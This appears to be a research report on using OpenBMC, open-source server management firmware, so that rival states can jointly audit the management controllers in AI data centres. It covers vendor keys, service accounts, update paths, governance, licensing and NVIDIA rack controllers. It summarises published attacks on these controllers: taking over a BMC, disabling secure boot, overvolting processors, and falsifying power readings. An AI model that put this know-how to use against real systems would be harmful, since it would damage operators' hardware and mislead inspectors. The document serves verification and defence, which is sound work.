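# OpenBMC and the joint audit of server management firmware

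## What a baseboard management controller does and how vendors control it

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's main board that monitors and controls the server independently of its main processors and operating system. Data-centre operators use it over a network to switch machines on and off, watch temperatures and power draw, recover systems that no longer start, and replace firmware, the low-level software that a device loads from its own memory chips. CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes BMCs as trusted components that allow remote management "even when the system is shut down".

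Most BMC firmware is proprietary. The main open-source alternative is OpenBMC, a Linux Foundation project that large cloud companies and server makers use or adapt. If states ever agree to monitor the servers that train and run AI systems, each server will be in a country that other states distrust and will contain a BMC from a company that someone distrusts. Could rival governments use open firmware to audit these controllers together, without relying on the vendor's claims? Here, "vendor" means any company that designs or sells the server, the BMC chip or the BMC firmware. A single machine often involves more than one such company.

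### The hardware and its connections

BMC chips are modest processors. *ARM* (Thai, 2025), a Linux kernel patch submitted by an Nvidia engineer, describes the BMC of Nvidia's GB200 NVL platform, a large AI system, as based on the AST2600. The Taiwanese company ASPEED designed this chip. Buildroot's *Aspeed AST2600 EVB*, a guide to the chip's evaluation board, lists a dual-core ARM processor, up to 2 GB of memory, and flash chips (memory that keeps its contents without power) for the firmware of both the BMC and the host, the server itself. ASPEED showed a successor in 2025, and ServeTheHome's *This is the ASPEED AST2700 Next-Gen BMC* says such chips go into almost every server.

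This hardware runs a full operating system, usually a version of Linux. In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) examined the management system of a common Supermicro server board and found Linux on a flash chip that served only the BMC, separate from the chip that holds the host's start-up firmware. They also found two network ports that gave access to the BMC, one for management only and one that the BMC could share with the host. Shared ports cause problems in practice. Kerner, reporting for Network World, explains that a BMC whose configuration resets can pick up an address on whatever network the shared port joins, and that researchers keep finding tens of thousands of BMCs on the open internet.

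A BMC keeps working when the server is switched off but still plugged in, because the power supply continues to send a small standby current to the BMC and its network port. An operator in another city can log in, see that the server is off, and start it.

What the BMC can do to the host depends on the wires between them. Sensor lines carry temperatures, fan speeds and supply voltages, and control lines switch the power. A console link lets a remote operator see the server's screen and type on its keyboard. Through "virtual media", a file on the operator's computer appears to the server as a USB drive, from which the server can start a new operating system. Many BMCs can also read and rewrite the flash chip that holds the host's start-up firmware. *Opening up the Baseboard Management Controller* (Frazelle, 2019) adds that the BMC often has direct access to the host's memory, because it sits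 on the same internal bus as network and graphics cards.

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* shows what an intruder can do with these connections. The company's offensive security team took over a BMC and used the remote console to change the host's start-up settings, which gave them a command line on the host's operating system without any user's password. They then wrote to the host's flash chip from the BMC and switched off secure boot, the start-up check that refuses firmware not signed with an approved key. The team did both on a real system. Neal Ziring, technical director of the cybersecurity directorate at the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, warned more generally that attackers could use BMC firmware to control a critical server remotely while bypassing traditional security tools. Those tools run on the host's operating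 system, which is separate from the BMC.

Operators communicate with BMCs through one of two standards. Intel and other companies published the older one, IPMI (Intelligent Platform Management Interface), in 1998. Its designers assumed that only trusted people would ever be on the management network. The specification reflects this assumption, since, as Frazelle notes, it requires a BMC to make the hash of a user's password available. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data, and nobody can practically run the calculation backwards. But an attacker who has the hash of a password can hash millions of guesses at leisure until one matches. The newer standard is Redfish, which the industry body DMTF first released in 2015. It uses ordinary web requests. *Firmware update over Redfish* (Geissler, 2019), a design note for OpenBMC, records that the project was moving to Redfish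 as its standard. After the security researcher HD Moore disclosed 123 vulnerabilities in BMCs and similar devices in 2026, including some in OpenBMC, Kerner advised network teams to favour Redfish over IPMI wherever possible.

A data centre's management plane consists of its BMCs, the network that connects them and the tools used to command them, and anyone who controls it has control of the machines.

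### One firmware update, from command to chip

The most far-reaching thing an operator can do through a BMC is replace the BMC's own firmware. The operator starts with an image, the binary file that will go onto the flash chip. According to OpenBMC's instructions, the image package contains a bootloader (the small program that starts everything else), the Linux kernel, a read-only and a writable file system, and a short text file called the manifest. The manifest gives the version, the machine model the image was built for, and the type of key used for the signature.

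A digital signature ties an image to its maker. The maker computes the image's hash and combines it with a private key, a secret number, to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the image and that nobody has altered it since. The BMC's existing firmware can store the public key openly, because the key cannot be used to create signatures.

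The operator's software now sends a Redfish request that either uploads the image directly or tells the BMC where to find it. For the second method, DMTF's *Redfish School FWUpdate* (2020) lists the parts of the request: the image's network address, the transfer protocol, and the components to update. The BMC then fetches the file and, on the servers that HPE describes, writes it to flash immediately.

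*Code Update Design* (Gill, 2023), a newer OpenBMC design last revised in June 2025, gives the clearest account of what happens inside the BMC during an update. The BMC's web server passes the image to an update program and immediately gives the operator a task number for tracking progress. The update program verifies the image. If verification fails, it marks the image invalid and stops. Otherwise it blocks reboots and other interruptions, writes the image, reports the percentage done, and marks the new version active. OpenBMC's instructions add a check that the machine name in the manifest matches the one in the running firmware, to avoid installing an image on the wrong model. Each part of the image goes to its own partition of the flash chip, and the BMC must restart to run the new firmware.

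The host's main processors don't need to take part in any of this. The same route also reaches components other than the BMC. Gill's design covers the host's start-up firmware, network cards, internal switches and programmable logic chips. Supermicro's *Firmware Inventory and Update Service*, a manual for a commercial product, covers a similar range. The product lets the operator apply some updates immediately or stage them for later.

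After an upload, OpenBMC gives each firmware image an eight-character identifier computed from the version text alone. Two images with different contents but the same version text would therefore have the same identifier, so it is not a fingerprint of the firmware, though it looks like one. An inspector who read it off a machine could use it to check only the version text entered by the image's maker, not the firmware's contents.

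### Four means of vendor control

A vendor can control a BMC in four ways. People discussing open firmware tend not to distinguish between them, and so overestimate how much openness helps.

**Secret source code.** Source code is the text that programmers write and that a build process turns into the firmware image. If a vendor keeps it private, everyone else has to work backwards from the image. NVIDIA's team had to do this with firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), whose BMC software runs in servers across the industry. They found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. A skilled team can therefore find flaws without the source code, but the work is slow, and it is hard for outsiders to argue that a given function is absent.

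Signing protects a server's firmware from tampering. The older Supermicro board that Chen and Oswald studied used unsigned firmware, which they could modify and install. A newer Supermicro board accepted only signed updates. But if only the vendor has the private key, the check also prevents the server's owner and any auditor from installing their own images.

Whoever runs the update channel writes the fixes, packages them for each model, chooses when to release them and delivers them. After NVIDIA reported its findings, AMI prepared the patches and coordinated their distribution across its customers, who depended on it for both. A vendor in this position could delay a fix for one customer, or send that customer a validly signed image that differs from everyone else's. The customer would have no obvious way to notice the different image. None of the sources here documents a vendor doing either.

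**Built-in accounts and service modes.** Vendors keep access to the machines they sell so that their technicians can repair them. IBM's *ASMI authority levels*, a manual for an older management interface, describes a service account that is active by default. The customer must call IBM for its password. The account can reset the administrator's password, although the administrator may disable the account. Kerner reports a cruder case at Supermicro, which added a hardcoded password to stop leaks of password hashes and so created a new way to bypass the login.

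IBM's newer arrangement, which runs on OpenBMC, is more careful. Reynolds (2023) describes it in *Security Working Group meeting*, the minutes of an OpenBMC security group. A customer who needs help gives IBM the server's serial number. An IBM representative creates an access file that names the serial number and a range of dates, and signs it with a private key that stays inside IBM. The customer's administrator uploads the file, the BMC checks it against a public key in its firmware, and the technician can log in until the file expires. Microsoft described a comparable system, Secure Unlock, at the same meeting. In that system, a service organisation receives information from the BMC's root of trust (the circuit that all other checks rely on) and returns an access token. One use of the token is to disable secure boot.

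These designs are sensible from a customer's point of view. IBM's procedure requires the administrator to upload the file, so an IBM technician who follows it cannot enter alone. The procedure offers much less protection to a third party who worries that the customer and the vendor might act together.

By itself, publishing the source code removes only the first means of control. IBM, for example, has published the code relevant to its service account. OpenBMC's *obmc phosphor image.bbappend*, a public build file for IBM machines, states that the service user has full administrator rights and access to the BMC's command line. The account still exists, and only IBM can sign the file that opens it. IBM still directs customers who lose their only administrator login to its support staff for an access file and a service password. In IBM Community's *ASMI*, a forum thread from March 2026, a user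 describes needing such a file from IBM to correct a network address on a recent machine.

Published code would let an auditor delete the account and build a cleaner image. This is a real gain if the BMC's owner controls the signing key, but the new image will not install on a BMC that accepts only the vendor's signature. The four means of control reinforce each other, so opening one of them has a limited effect while the vendor still holds the keys.

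### How far a BMC's physical power reaches

Remote control of a server's power can be used to damage the server permanently, as Chen and Oswald showed in 2023. On the Supermicro X11SSL-CF, a widely used board, the voltage regulator that feeds the main processor was also connected to the BMC. Through the management interfaces, they raised the processor's supply voltage to nearly twice its rated maximum for about a millisecond. Two such pulses destroyed an Intel Xeon processor. They repeated the experiment on a second, identical processor with the same result, then stopped for environmental and financial reasons.

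Lowering the voltage caused calculation errors inside Intel's SGX, a protected area of the processor meant to keep secrets even from the machine's owner. In 253 trials over about nine hours, 194 gave faulty results, and 66 of those were enough to recover a secret cryptographic key.

The attacks had considerable limits. They needed administrator rights on the host or access to the BMC, and Chen and Oswald destroyed only two processors, both of an older generation. They also crashed two other Supermicro boards of the same series, but did not try to damage them because they were on loan. An ASRock board with a different regulator only lost power, though someone had to restore it in person. The newer Supermicro X12 board resisted the attacks because it accepted only signed updates, filtered commands to the regulator, and kept the regulator off the main processor's bus. Intel found its own server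 boards unaffected. The study did not test any AI accelerators, so the result does not show that a BMC can burn out a modern AI cluster.

It does show that part of the weakness lay in the board's wiring and in a regulator without a fixed upper limit, which an audit of the BMC's source code might miss. SGX's attestation, a signed report of what the processor has loaded, also did not cover the BMC, because the BMC starts from its own flash chip. A remote checker could have received a clean report about the processor while compromised firmware ran on the BMC.

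### Three parties and what they fear

Suppose one state (the host state) agrees to let another (the inspecting state) monitor some of the AI servers on the host state's territory. The vendor may be from either state.

A host state that buys its servers from a company in the inspecting state has reason to fear espionage, because a BMC can show a server's console, and often read its memory, without leaving a trace in the operating system's logs. The host state also has to consider remote shutdown, since a power-off command or a deliberately broken update sent to every machine at once could stop a national computing programme during a diplomatic crisis. It would be odd for the host state to accept monitoring under an agreement while leaving a rival's supplier able to shut down its servers.

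The main danger for the inspecting state is false data. Inspectors would naturally monitor power draw and temperature to judge how hard a cluster is working, and the BMC collects both. Firmware that lowered every power reading by a third could make a busy cluster look half idle. This concern is greatest when the vendor belongs to the host state, but it remains with a foreign vendor because the host state houses the machines and could try to replace the firmware.

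The vendor also has concerns. An audit may require it to show its code to a foreign government, which the company sees as another kind of espionage, and an accusation from either side could cause it to lose a market.

All of this is based on what BMCs can do, not on a proven record of governments doing it. In the best-known public accusation, Bloomberg reported in 2018 that China had placed tiny backdoor chips on Supermicro boards. Chen and Oswald call that story incorrect and widely disproven, but they also cite other researchers who showed the same year that an attacker could tamper with the BMC firmware of Supermicro boards without adding a chip. Such suspicions are hard to settle without a way to check, and a useful check would have to establish five things.

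1. **The source is complete.** The auditors have all the code that goes into the image, including the vendor's private additions and any component that normally arrives only as a finished binary.
2. **The source is sound.** It contains no deliberate backdoor and no accidental flaw that would serve as well as one. Every service account and access token in it is known to both states, and they have decided what to do about each.
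3. **The image comes from that source.** A vendor could publish clean code and ship something else, so the auditors need to connect the text they reviewed to the binary file, bit for bit.
4. **That image is what runs.** It has to be on the flash chip of each monitored server, and in operation, for as long as the agreement lasts. A version number reported over the network does not prove this.
5. **Nothing beneath or beside the firmware can override it.** Beneath it are the BMC chip and whatever code that chip runs before the image starts. Beside it are the other controllers on the board, the channel from the host's operating system into the BMC, and any private key that can still sign a replacement.

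## The OpenBMC project, its users and its variants

The name "OpenBMC" can refer to a shared public codebase, separately maintained copies of it, a separate and older Facebook project with the same name, or commercial products whose makers may publish only part of their code. An auditor needs to know which of these a server runs to judge how much of its firmware two rival states could read together.

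### Two projects with one name

Facebook, now called Meta, wrote the first OpenBMC in 2014 for a network switch called Wedge. As usual, the company had left the BMC software to its hardware partner, but new requirements kept arriving, and each one brought more coordination and delay. In *Birth of “OpenBMC”*, Facebook also complained more generally that hardware makers wrote BMC software while designing a board and stopped when the board was finished. After that, Facebook had to wait for the maker to fix any bug, and nobody could reuse the closed code on the next generation of hardware.

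Four engineers built a replacement at a hackathon. Within 24 hours they had an image that could accept a remote login, change fan speeds, switch on the host's processor and blink lights. Eight months later a fuller version was in production on Wedge, and Facebook published the code.

IBM and the hosting company Rackspace started their own open BMC firmware in 2015 and also called it OpenBMC. In March 2018 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched a joint project under that name. IBM supplied the code, and Facebook, Google, Intel and Microsoft supported the project (Zemlin, 2018, *OpenBMC Project Community Comes Together at The Linux Foundation*). The shared code descends from IBM's, and Facebook went on developing its own repository, although Frazelle describes the joint project as a merger of the two earlier ones. Programmers call a project's shared public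 code "upstream" and a separately maintained copy with its own changes a "fork".

Zemlin gives several reasons why closed firmware had become impractical for cloud companies. Faults that appear across a very large fleet are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, so operators wanted code they could debug themselves. They also wanted to choose their own security arrangements and to manage BMCs with ordinary Linux tools instead of each vendor's. These reasons all concern an operator's control of its own machines, and neither Zemlin nor Facebook mentions a need to prove to an outsider what the machines run.

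### How developers assemble the firmware

OpenBMC is a small but complete Linux system, built with Yocto, a set of tools for making custom Linux systems. Yocto builds each component from a recipe, a short file that gives the component's source location, version and build instructions. Developers group recipes into layers. Facebook's original design had a common layer for all boards, a layer for each family of BMC chip (including the bootloader and the Linux kernel), and a layer for each board.

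Upstream also uses layers, many of them named after vendors. To build an image, a developer specifies the target machine, and Yocto combines the layers that machine needs. Two servers running upstream OpenBMC may therefore share most of their code but have different drivers, settings and vendor programs.

OpenBMC's main repository consists largely of recipes and configuration, while the source code of most OpenBMC services is in other repositories. A recipe identifies the version it needs by its commit, a recorded state of the code with its own hash. In a copy of the main repository from June 2026, each of the five latest changes moved one component to a newer commit, and developers made all five within about 30 hours.

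The code changes so quickly that release numbers are a poor guide to it, and published sources disagree about which release is the latest. The repository's release page shows that version 2.18.0, of 30 May 2025, was still the latest in September 2026. The OpenBMC website still announces version 2.10. *OpenBMC Security in Practice* (2025), a paper by the security company Eclypsium, dates the main project's latest release to 16 May 2023. The paper's figures come from early 2025, so it probably predates version 2.18.0.

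Development has continued since then. In *openbmc/linux dev-6.18*, Jeffery (2025) announced a branch that moved the project to a newer long-term version of the Linux kernel. Code written after May 2025 has no release number yet, so two states that want to review the same firmware should agree on a commit.

### One sensor reading, from chip to Redfish reply

When the BMC starts, a standard Linux program called systemd launches and supervises many small services. One may control the fans and another may record events. The services communicate over D-Bus, a message channel on which a program can publish values for other programs to read, or accept requests from them. A temperature reading typically takes this route:

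1. A sensor chip on the board measures the temperature and stores the result in a register, a small memory location that the BMC can read over a pair of wires.
2. A driver in the BMC's Linux kernel reads the register and presents the result as a file. For a temperature of 45.25 °C the file contains the number 45250, because Linux gives temperatures in thousandths of a degree.
3. A sensor service reads the file at regular intervals, converts the number into degrees and publishes it on D-Bus under the sensor's name. The service gets its list of sensors from a description of the board, which another service, Entity Manager, makes available.
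4. An operator's software sends a Redfish request for that sensor to the BMC's web server, a program called bmcweb.
5. The web server checks the operator's credentials, finds the service that publishes the reading, fetches the value over D-Bus and returns a short structured text containing 45.25 and the unit.

Power readings follow a similar route. Nothing along it proves that the reported number matches the measurement, so a false value could enter at the driver, the sensor service or the web server. It could also enter through the board description, which can contain scale factors for converting raw measurements. A dishonest vendor could understate power draw just by putting a wrong scale factor in a configuration file, and an audit that didn't check these files would miss it.

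Dividing OpenBMC into services makes cooperation easier because each company can write its own programs without changing everyone else's. Frazelle points out that it also lets each vendor enable extra services in its own version, which makes the firmware harder to debug and audit. A closed service on D-Bus can read what other services publish and request actions from them, unless the firmware restricts it. A review of only the open services would not check for this.

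Christian Svensson of Google started u-bmc, a smaller alternative to OpenBMC that drops IPMI and has no separate bootloader. Auditors would have less code to read, but when Frazelle wrote in 2019, u-bmc supported only two older ASPEED chips.

### Who decides, who merges and who hears about flaws

A Technical Steering Committee oversees the project under the charter that OpenBMC (2018) adopted. The committee's first voting members were the committers, the people with permission to change the code. A contributor becomes a committer if a majority of existing committers agree. The committee aims for consensus, and if it has to vote, each member has one vote.

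The charter prohibits the project from excluding participants because of competing interests, and any criteria for taking part must be reasonable and apply equally to everyone. Under these rules, engineers from rival states can contribute on equal terms, though sanctions may complicate this. The legal structure is less neutral, because LF Projects, a company registered in the US state of Delaware, owns the project's trademarks and must approve any amendment to the charter.

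By 2021 the steering committee was worried about fragmentation. OpenBMC's *Call for volunteers* describes contributors duplicating each other's work without thinking about maintenance or compatibility. This led to the creation of a second body, the Technical Oversight Forum. *Introducing the OpenBMC technical oversight forum* (Bishop, 2021) explains that the steering committee would act more like a board, while the forum led the technical work. The forum approves new layers and repositories and supervises the maintainers, who look after individual repositories and decide which changes to merge.

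The forum's founding document says that "Velocity should be favored over perfection", but that this does not excuse ignoring well-reasoned objections. That suits companies with products to ship, but states checking each other's compliance might well prefer a slower pace.

Developers earn votes in forum elections by writing and reviewing code. Under OpenBMC's *TOF Membership and Voting*, they receive three points for a change of ten lines or more and one point for a substantial code review. Fifteen points in six months give a developer a vote, and a hundred points give a vote that counts three times. Five ten-line changes are therefore enough to qualify, although the forum may exclude code that serves only one company.

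The electorate is small. In the September 2025 results, each deciding round had 57 votes, and one seat was won by 29 votes to 28 (Williams, 2025, *TOF elections for 2025H2*). The most active developers' votes count three times, so there were probably fewer than 57 voters. The next election, in spring 2026, had seven candidates for four seats. *TOF elections for 2026H1* (Williams, 2026) called this the largest field in the forum's history.

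A government or company could therefore gain influence by paying engineers to do useful, ordinary work. The rules provide some protection, since no employer may normally hold more than two of the seven seats and members are supposed to represent the developers, not their companies. But under the forum's 2021 rules, a disputed proposal fails if more than one member votes against it at a meeting, so two members from the same employer could block it.

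States auditing a fixed copy of the code do not need to win any of these elections. They would still rely on the upstream project for fixes and would have to review each one before installing it.

Automated tests help auditors somewhat with that review. When a member of the project submits a change, a server compiles it, builds a firmware image and runs the image in QEMU, a program that imitates the hardware. If the change comes from an outsider, a reviewer must first look at it and start the tests by hand. The tests can show that a feature works and that a change has not broken other features, but they are not designed to find a hidden function that stays inactive during testing.

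Each contributor must also sign a legal agreement stating that the code is their own work, or submit it separately with details of its source. This lets an auditor trace each change to a person and often an employer, but it does not show that the change is harmless.

OpenBMC handles security reports separately and in private. An earlier version of its *Security response team guidelines* puts the team under the steering committee's control. The team acknowledges a report within a day, works out whether the flaw is in OpenBMC, in a component from another project or only in a customised version, and keeps the matter private until it publishes an advisory. Code review of a serious fix may also be private.

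Membership of this team may be the most sensitive part of the project's governance for rival states. Individuals join, but under the guidelines their organisations are the real members and should share reports internally, with care. A company in one state may therefore learn of a serious flaw before anyone in the other state does. Confidentiality protects users until a fix is ready, so publishing every report immediately would be a poor remedy. Each state could instead nominate an organisation that specialises in BMC security research, since such organisations can qualify for membership. The guidelines require a compelling reason for admission, however, and it is uncertain whether the committee would accept a body acting for a government.

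### What the Apache licence allows vendors to keep closed

Upstream OpenBMC uses the Apache License 2.0, a permissive licence. Anyone may copy the code, change it and sell the result without releasing any source code. A company that distributes the firmware must pass on the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and indicate its changes in any source files it releases.

Under the contributor agreements attached to the OpenBMC charter, contributors keep their copyright but grant everyone a permanent, irrevocable right to use, modify and redistribute the work. A vendor can take a sensor service from upstream, add a function to it and ship only the compiled binary. The upstream version remains public, but it no longer matches what the server runs.

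Other parts of an OpenBMC image, including the Linux kernel, the U-Boot bootloader and BusyBox (a collection of basic commands), are licensed under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL) instead. A vendor that distributes these in binary form must make the matching source code available. An auditor can therefore expect to see a vendor's changes to the kernel, but has no comparable right to see its changes to the web server or the sensor services. As the route of a temperature reading shows, the vendor can alter a reported value in those services as easily as in the kernel.

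The GPL requires source code to be published only when someone distributes the software. A cloud company that modifies the firmware and installs it only on servers it owns can keep all its changes private, including changes to the kernel. Many of the largest AI clusters belong to such companies, so an agreement between states would have to include its own requirement to disclose the code.

### What Meta, Google and Microsoft run

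A company can build upstream OpenBMC code for its machine without private changes, maintain a public fork whose differences from upstream anyone can inspect, or make a closed product that combines OpenBMC code with additions that only the company and its chosen customers can read. One company may do all three for different machines.

Meta's public repository is still separate from upstream. An April 2026 copy of Facebook's *OpenBMC* has more than 17,500 commits, its own common, chip and board layers, and its own build script. Its documentation, which also uses the Apache licence, lists switches, storage systems and servers.

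Meta also takes part in the upstream project. An earlier list of steering committee members, preserved in Nvidia's copy of the OpenBMC documentation, includes Patrick Williams of Meta. Ferramentas Linux's *OpenBMC 2.18 Released* (2025), a blog post rather than an authoritative record, names Meta's Yosemite4 and Tioga Pass among the platforms that upstream supports. Tioga Pass, a two-processor server, also appears in Meta's own repository, so an inspector could not tell from the model name alone which of two different codebases to review. Yosemite4 is missing from the list in Meta's repository. Meta may be moving newer servers to upstream, but two lists of supported hardware cannot establish what its data centres run.

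Google follows upstream closely. Its "gbmc" site hosts a current copy of the OpenBMC main repository and the project's kernel branch, where *Merge tag 'v6.18.5' into for/openbmc/dev-6.18* (Jeffery, 2026) records an update in January 2026. Benjamin Fair of Google is on the same list of steering committee members as Williams. None of this identifies the image Google runs on its servers, and that image could contain any number of private services.

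Microsoft's current use is even less clear. The company was one of the project's founders in 2018, and in 2023 its engineers described its Secure Unlock system to the OpenBMC security group, but neither fact shows what firmware its servers run today.

Public evidence confirms that all three companies have taken part in the project, but it does not show which firmware any particular machine of theirs runs. That information can come only from the companies or from inspecting the machines.

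### Server makers and firmware suppliers

According to Eclypsium, 72 companies had contributed to OpenBMC by early 2025, and its repository had more than 900 forks. The table below shows how the main variants relate to upstream and what an auditor would need besides the upstream code.

| Variant | Relation to upstream | What an auditor would also need |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Supplied the original code; publishes build files upstream but numbers its own firmware versions | The exact commit and any additions behind each IBM version |
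| Intel | Fork for Intel's server platforms, with its own version numbers | The source for the particular platform and version |
| Nvidia | Public fork | Proof that the published code matches the firmware on its AI servers |
| Facebook's *OpenBMC* | Separate codebase with the same name | A review of its own, since findings about upstream may not apply |
| AMI MegaRAC OneTree | Commercial product derived from OpenBMC | AMI's private additions, under an agreement with AMI |
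| AMI OneTree Community Edition | Open-source package based on OpenBMC | A comparison with the commercial edition |

A vendor's place in this table can vary by machine. Eclypsium examined a Dell server and a recent Supermicro board as OpenBMC implementations, but both vendors also sell machines with other management firmware. Upstream's list of supported machines includes some boards with incomplete ports. The OpenBMC documentation warns that support for some boards "may be fairly limited", and that the fans on a supported board may run constantly at full speed under upstream firmware.

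AMI's newer product, MegaRAC OneTree, adds features to OpenBMC, including two-factor login, encrypted backups and support for more storage devices. AMI also transfers upstream fixes into its own version and publishes a release every quarter. In a paper written in close cooperation with AMI, Eclypsium judges OneTree the best of the implementations it compared, partly because other versions lag behind on security fixes. Because of that cooperation, the ranking is not independent. The paper's description of AMI's additions is more useful, since it shows how much a product can differ from its upstream code.

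AMI (2026) launched the Community Edition on 28 April 2026 and presented it as a tool for controlling "AI factories", the industry's name for large AI data centres. An open edition from such a widely used supplier could give auditors a common starting point. Its value for a particular server depends on how closely it matches the commercial firmware installed there. If AMI's customers add their own code to the commercial edition before shipping it, even a thorough review of the Community Edition would cover only the code it shares with the firmware they ship.

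### Chinese companies and openUBMC

An audit between rival states would probably have to include servers made in China. Ferramentas Linux lists a server from at least one Chinese company, ByteDance's G220A, among the hardware that upstream OpenBMC supports. Chinese and American engineers therefore have some code in common for at least one machine.

Huawei's openUBMC is a separate project from OpenBMC, despite the similar name. It has its own community, and neither the OpenBMC charter nor the current OpenBMC documentation mentions it. It could still contain OpenBMC code, because the Apache licence would allow Huawei to copy components without asking permission, but whether it does is unconfirmed. Any relation between OpenBMC and the management firmware of H3C, another large Chinese server maker, is also unconfirmed.

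An auditor with access to the source code could check this fairly quickly. Many OpenBMC components have names beginning with "phosphor", and its services use D-Bus names containing "openbmc_project". Copied files should still have their original copyright notices, since the Apache licence requires anyone who republishes them to keep these. A search for matching passages of code could find copies even if someone had removed the names. If the product is closed, finding no match would be weaker evidence, because the auditors could search only the files the vendor gave them.

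If openUBMC turns out to be a separate codebase, a joint audit of American and Chinese servers would need two full reviews. Each state would also know one codebase much better than the other, and would have reason to worry that the other side had found flaws in the less familiar one and not reported them. Some work could still count for both reviews, because BMC firmware from different makers often uses the Linux kernel and common encryption libraries, and a flaw in one of those could affect servers on both sides.

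## Finding the source code that matches a given AI server

Knowing that a server uses OpenBMC narrows the search for its source code but is not enough to identify it. Jeffery (2024), in *Improving people's experience with technical engagement in OpenBMC*, asked people who worked with the project what troubled them and summed up their answers as "fragmentation", which included a worry that forks were splitting the project's identity. AI servers make the search harder because a single machine contains several management controllers, each with its own firmware.

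### The controllers in one rack

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of equipment that links 72 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, so they can work as one machine. The GPUs sit in compute trays, flat servers with their own main processors. Switch trays carry data between the GPUs, and power shelves supply electricity. NVIDIA (2026) lists the firmware for all of these in the release notes for its own DGX version of the rack.

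Each compute tray has a host BMC for the whole tray and a hardware management controller (HMC) for the board that carries the GPUs. The HMC is easy to overlook. For example, the compute tray entry in Lenovo's *Management options*, a guide to the newer GB300 rack, mentions only the host BMC. But according to NVIDIA's release notes, the HMC's firmware bundle also contains the GPU firmware and the main processors' start-up firmware, while the host BMC's bundle contains only the BMC image and the firmware of its root of trust.

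The tray's BlueField card, a network card with its own processors, has another BMC. NVIDIA (2025) describes this BMC's firmware as based on OpenBMC. NVIDIA's *BlueField BMC Software Overview* explains that the BMC can switch the card's power and load start-up software onto the card.

Switch trays also have BMCs, which separate management of the switch hardware from control of the traffic. According to NVIDIA's manual for the trays, some cloud providers require this separation. One firmware inventory that NVIDIA prints for a switch tray has 11 entries, at least five of which are roots of trust for the BMC, the main processor, a programmable chip and two switch chips. Power shelves have a power management controller, whose firmware comes from other companies. The suppliers are Delta and Lite-On in NVIDIA's July 2026 component list, *DGX GBx00_Bx00_SPOD_NMC 2.3.1* (2026).

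| Controller | What it manages | Firmware in NVIDIA's lists for the GB200 rack | Public source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host BMC | Compute tray | GB200Nvl-25.06-A | Board support in upstream OpenBMC and some NVIDIA services |
| HMC | GPU board | GB200Nvl-25.06-A | Some NVIDIA services; no complete match confirmed |
| BlueField BMC | Network and data-processing card | No separate entry | OpenBMC base; no complete match confirmed |
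| Switch BMC | NVLink switch tray | 88.0002.1336 | None confirmed |
| Power management controller | Power shelf | 3.2.4 (Delta) or 1.3.10 (Lite-On) | None confirmed |

NVIDIA says its next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 GPUs. Gigabyte's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists four GPUs per tray, so a full rack has 18 compute trays. If each tray contains a host BMC, an HMC and a BlueField BMC, the rack has 54 management controllers, not counting those in the switches and power shelves.

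Version labels do not reliably identify the hardware, let alone the source code. NVIDIA's GB300 release notes (2025) list BMC and HMC images whose labels still begin with "GB200Nvl", and they include a fix for GB300 systems that were displayed as GB200. The same product name can also cover different firmware. NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* warns that the packages for its DGX SuperPOD clusters differ from those for the GB200 reference design, which other manufacturers build on. An inspector therefore has to record the exact package for each controller in each rack, along with its hash.

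### What adapting OpenBMC to a board involves

The OpenBMC project calls moving its software to a new board, or porting, a "non-trivial undertaking". It recommends having the manufacturer's circuit diagrams and warns that working without them is harder and more likely to damage the hardware. A port consists of several kinds of material, and some of each is public for NVIDIA's boards.

**The device tree** is a text file that describes which chips are on the board and how they connect to the BMC. The Linux kernel needs this file because it cannot discover most of those chips by itself. NVIDIA submitted one for the Vera Rubin NVL72's BMC in 2026. Phoronix's *NVIDIA VR-NVL BMC Device Tree Being Upstreamed For OpenBMC Support* reported an early version of 901 lines for a controller based on the AST2600 chip. Huang (2026) posted the fourth version, titled *Add NVIDIA VR-NVL BMC*, on 28 July, and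 the file had grown to 923 lines. Kernel developers were still discussing it two days later.

Huang's file contains a map of the BMC's storage. The main flash chip holds 64 MiB, with 896 KiB for the bootloader, 9 MiB for the kernel and almost 54 MiB for a read-only file system. The last 4 KiB belong to the root of trust. The map leaves 128 KiB between the bootloader and the kernel unassigned, so an auditor should check what is there.

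Another flash chip holds the bootloader's settings, a 16 MiB writable file system and 40 MiB of logs. An image for the main chip includes none of this. In OpenBMC's common layout for this kind of storage, a file in the writable area can override a file with the same name in the image, so two BMCs with identical images could behave differently.

The signal names in the file also show that the host BMC has output lines to reset the HMC, put the HMC into recovery mode, slow the main processors and reset the root of trust that guards the BlueField card's BMC. Comments beside two of the connections describe the HMC as a "proxy" for sensor readings and hardware identity records, so some of the host BMC's data about the GPU board seems to come through the HMC. A review of the host BMC alone could confirm that it passes on those readings without changing them, but not that the HMC reports them correctly.

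The **board configuration** is the description of the board that the sensor services read. Upstream OpenBMC has had a configuration file for the GB200 module since August 2024. According to OpenBMC's change history, an engineer at the Taiwanese manufacturer Quanta wrote the file and tested it on a system called Catalina. Separate start-up code in OpenBMC resets the GB200 board's USB hubs and checks whether an HMC is present, so the same board support has to work on machines with or without one.

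Linux already has drivers for many of the chips in NVIDIA's device tree, because they are common parts from other manufacturers. The bootloader needs its own board description, which Huang submitted separately to OpenBMC's copy of U-Boot.

**Vendor services** are programs that the vendor writes for its own hardware. NVIDIA's system management service, *nsmd*, is public but incomplete. Its build instructions include copying a header, a file of shared definitions, from an internal NVIDIA server that outsiders cannot reach. The instructions for another NVIDIA component require the version of one library to match a script in a private repository. Both sets of instructions are for a developer's own computer, so the production build may obtain the same material differently, but an auditor would still need NVIDIA to provide it.

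The source for one board is spread across the kernel, the bootloader, OpenBMC's main repository, its configuration files and the vendor's own repositories. "The matching source" means a list of commits, one for each repository, and the vendor's build settings.

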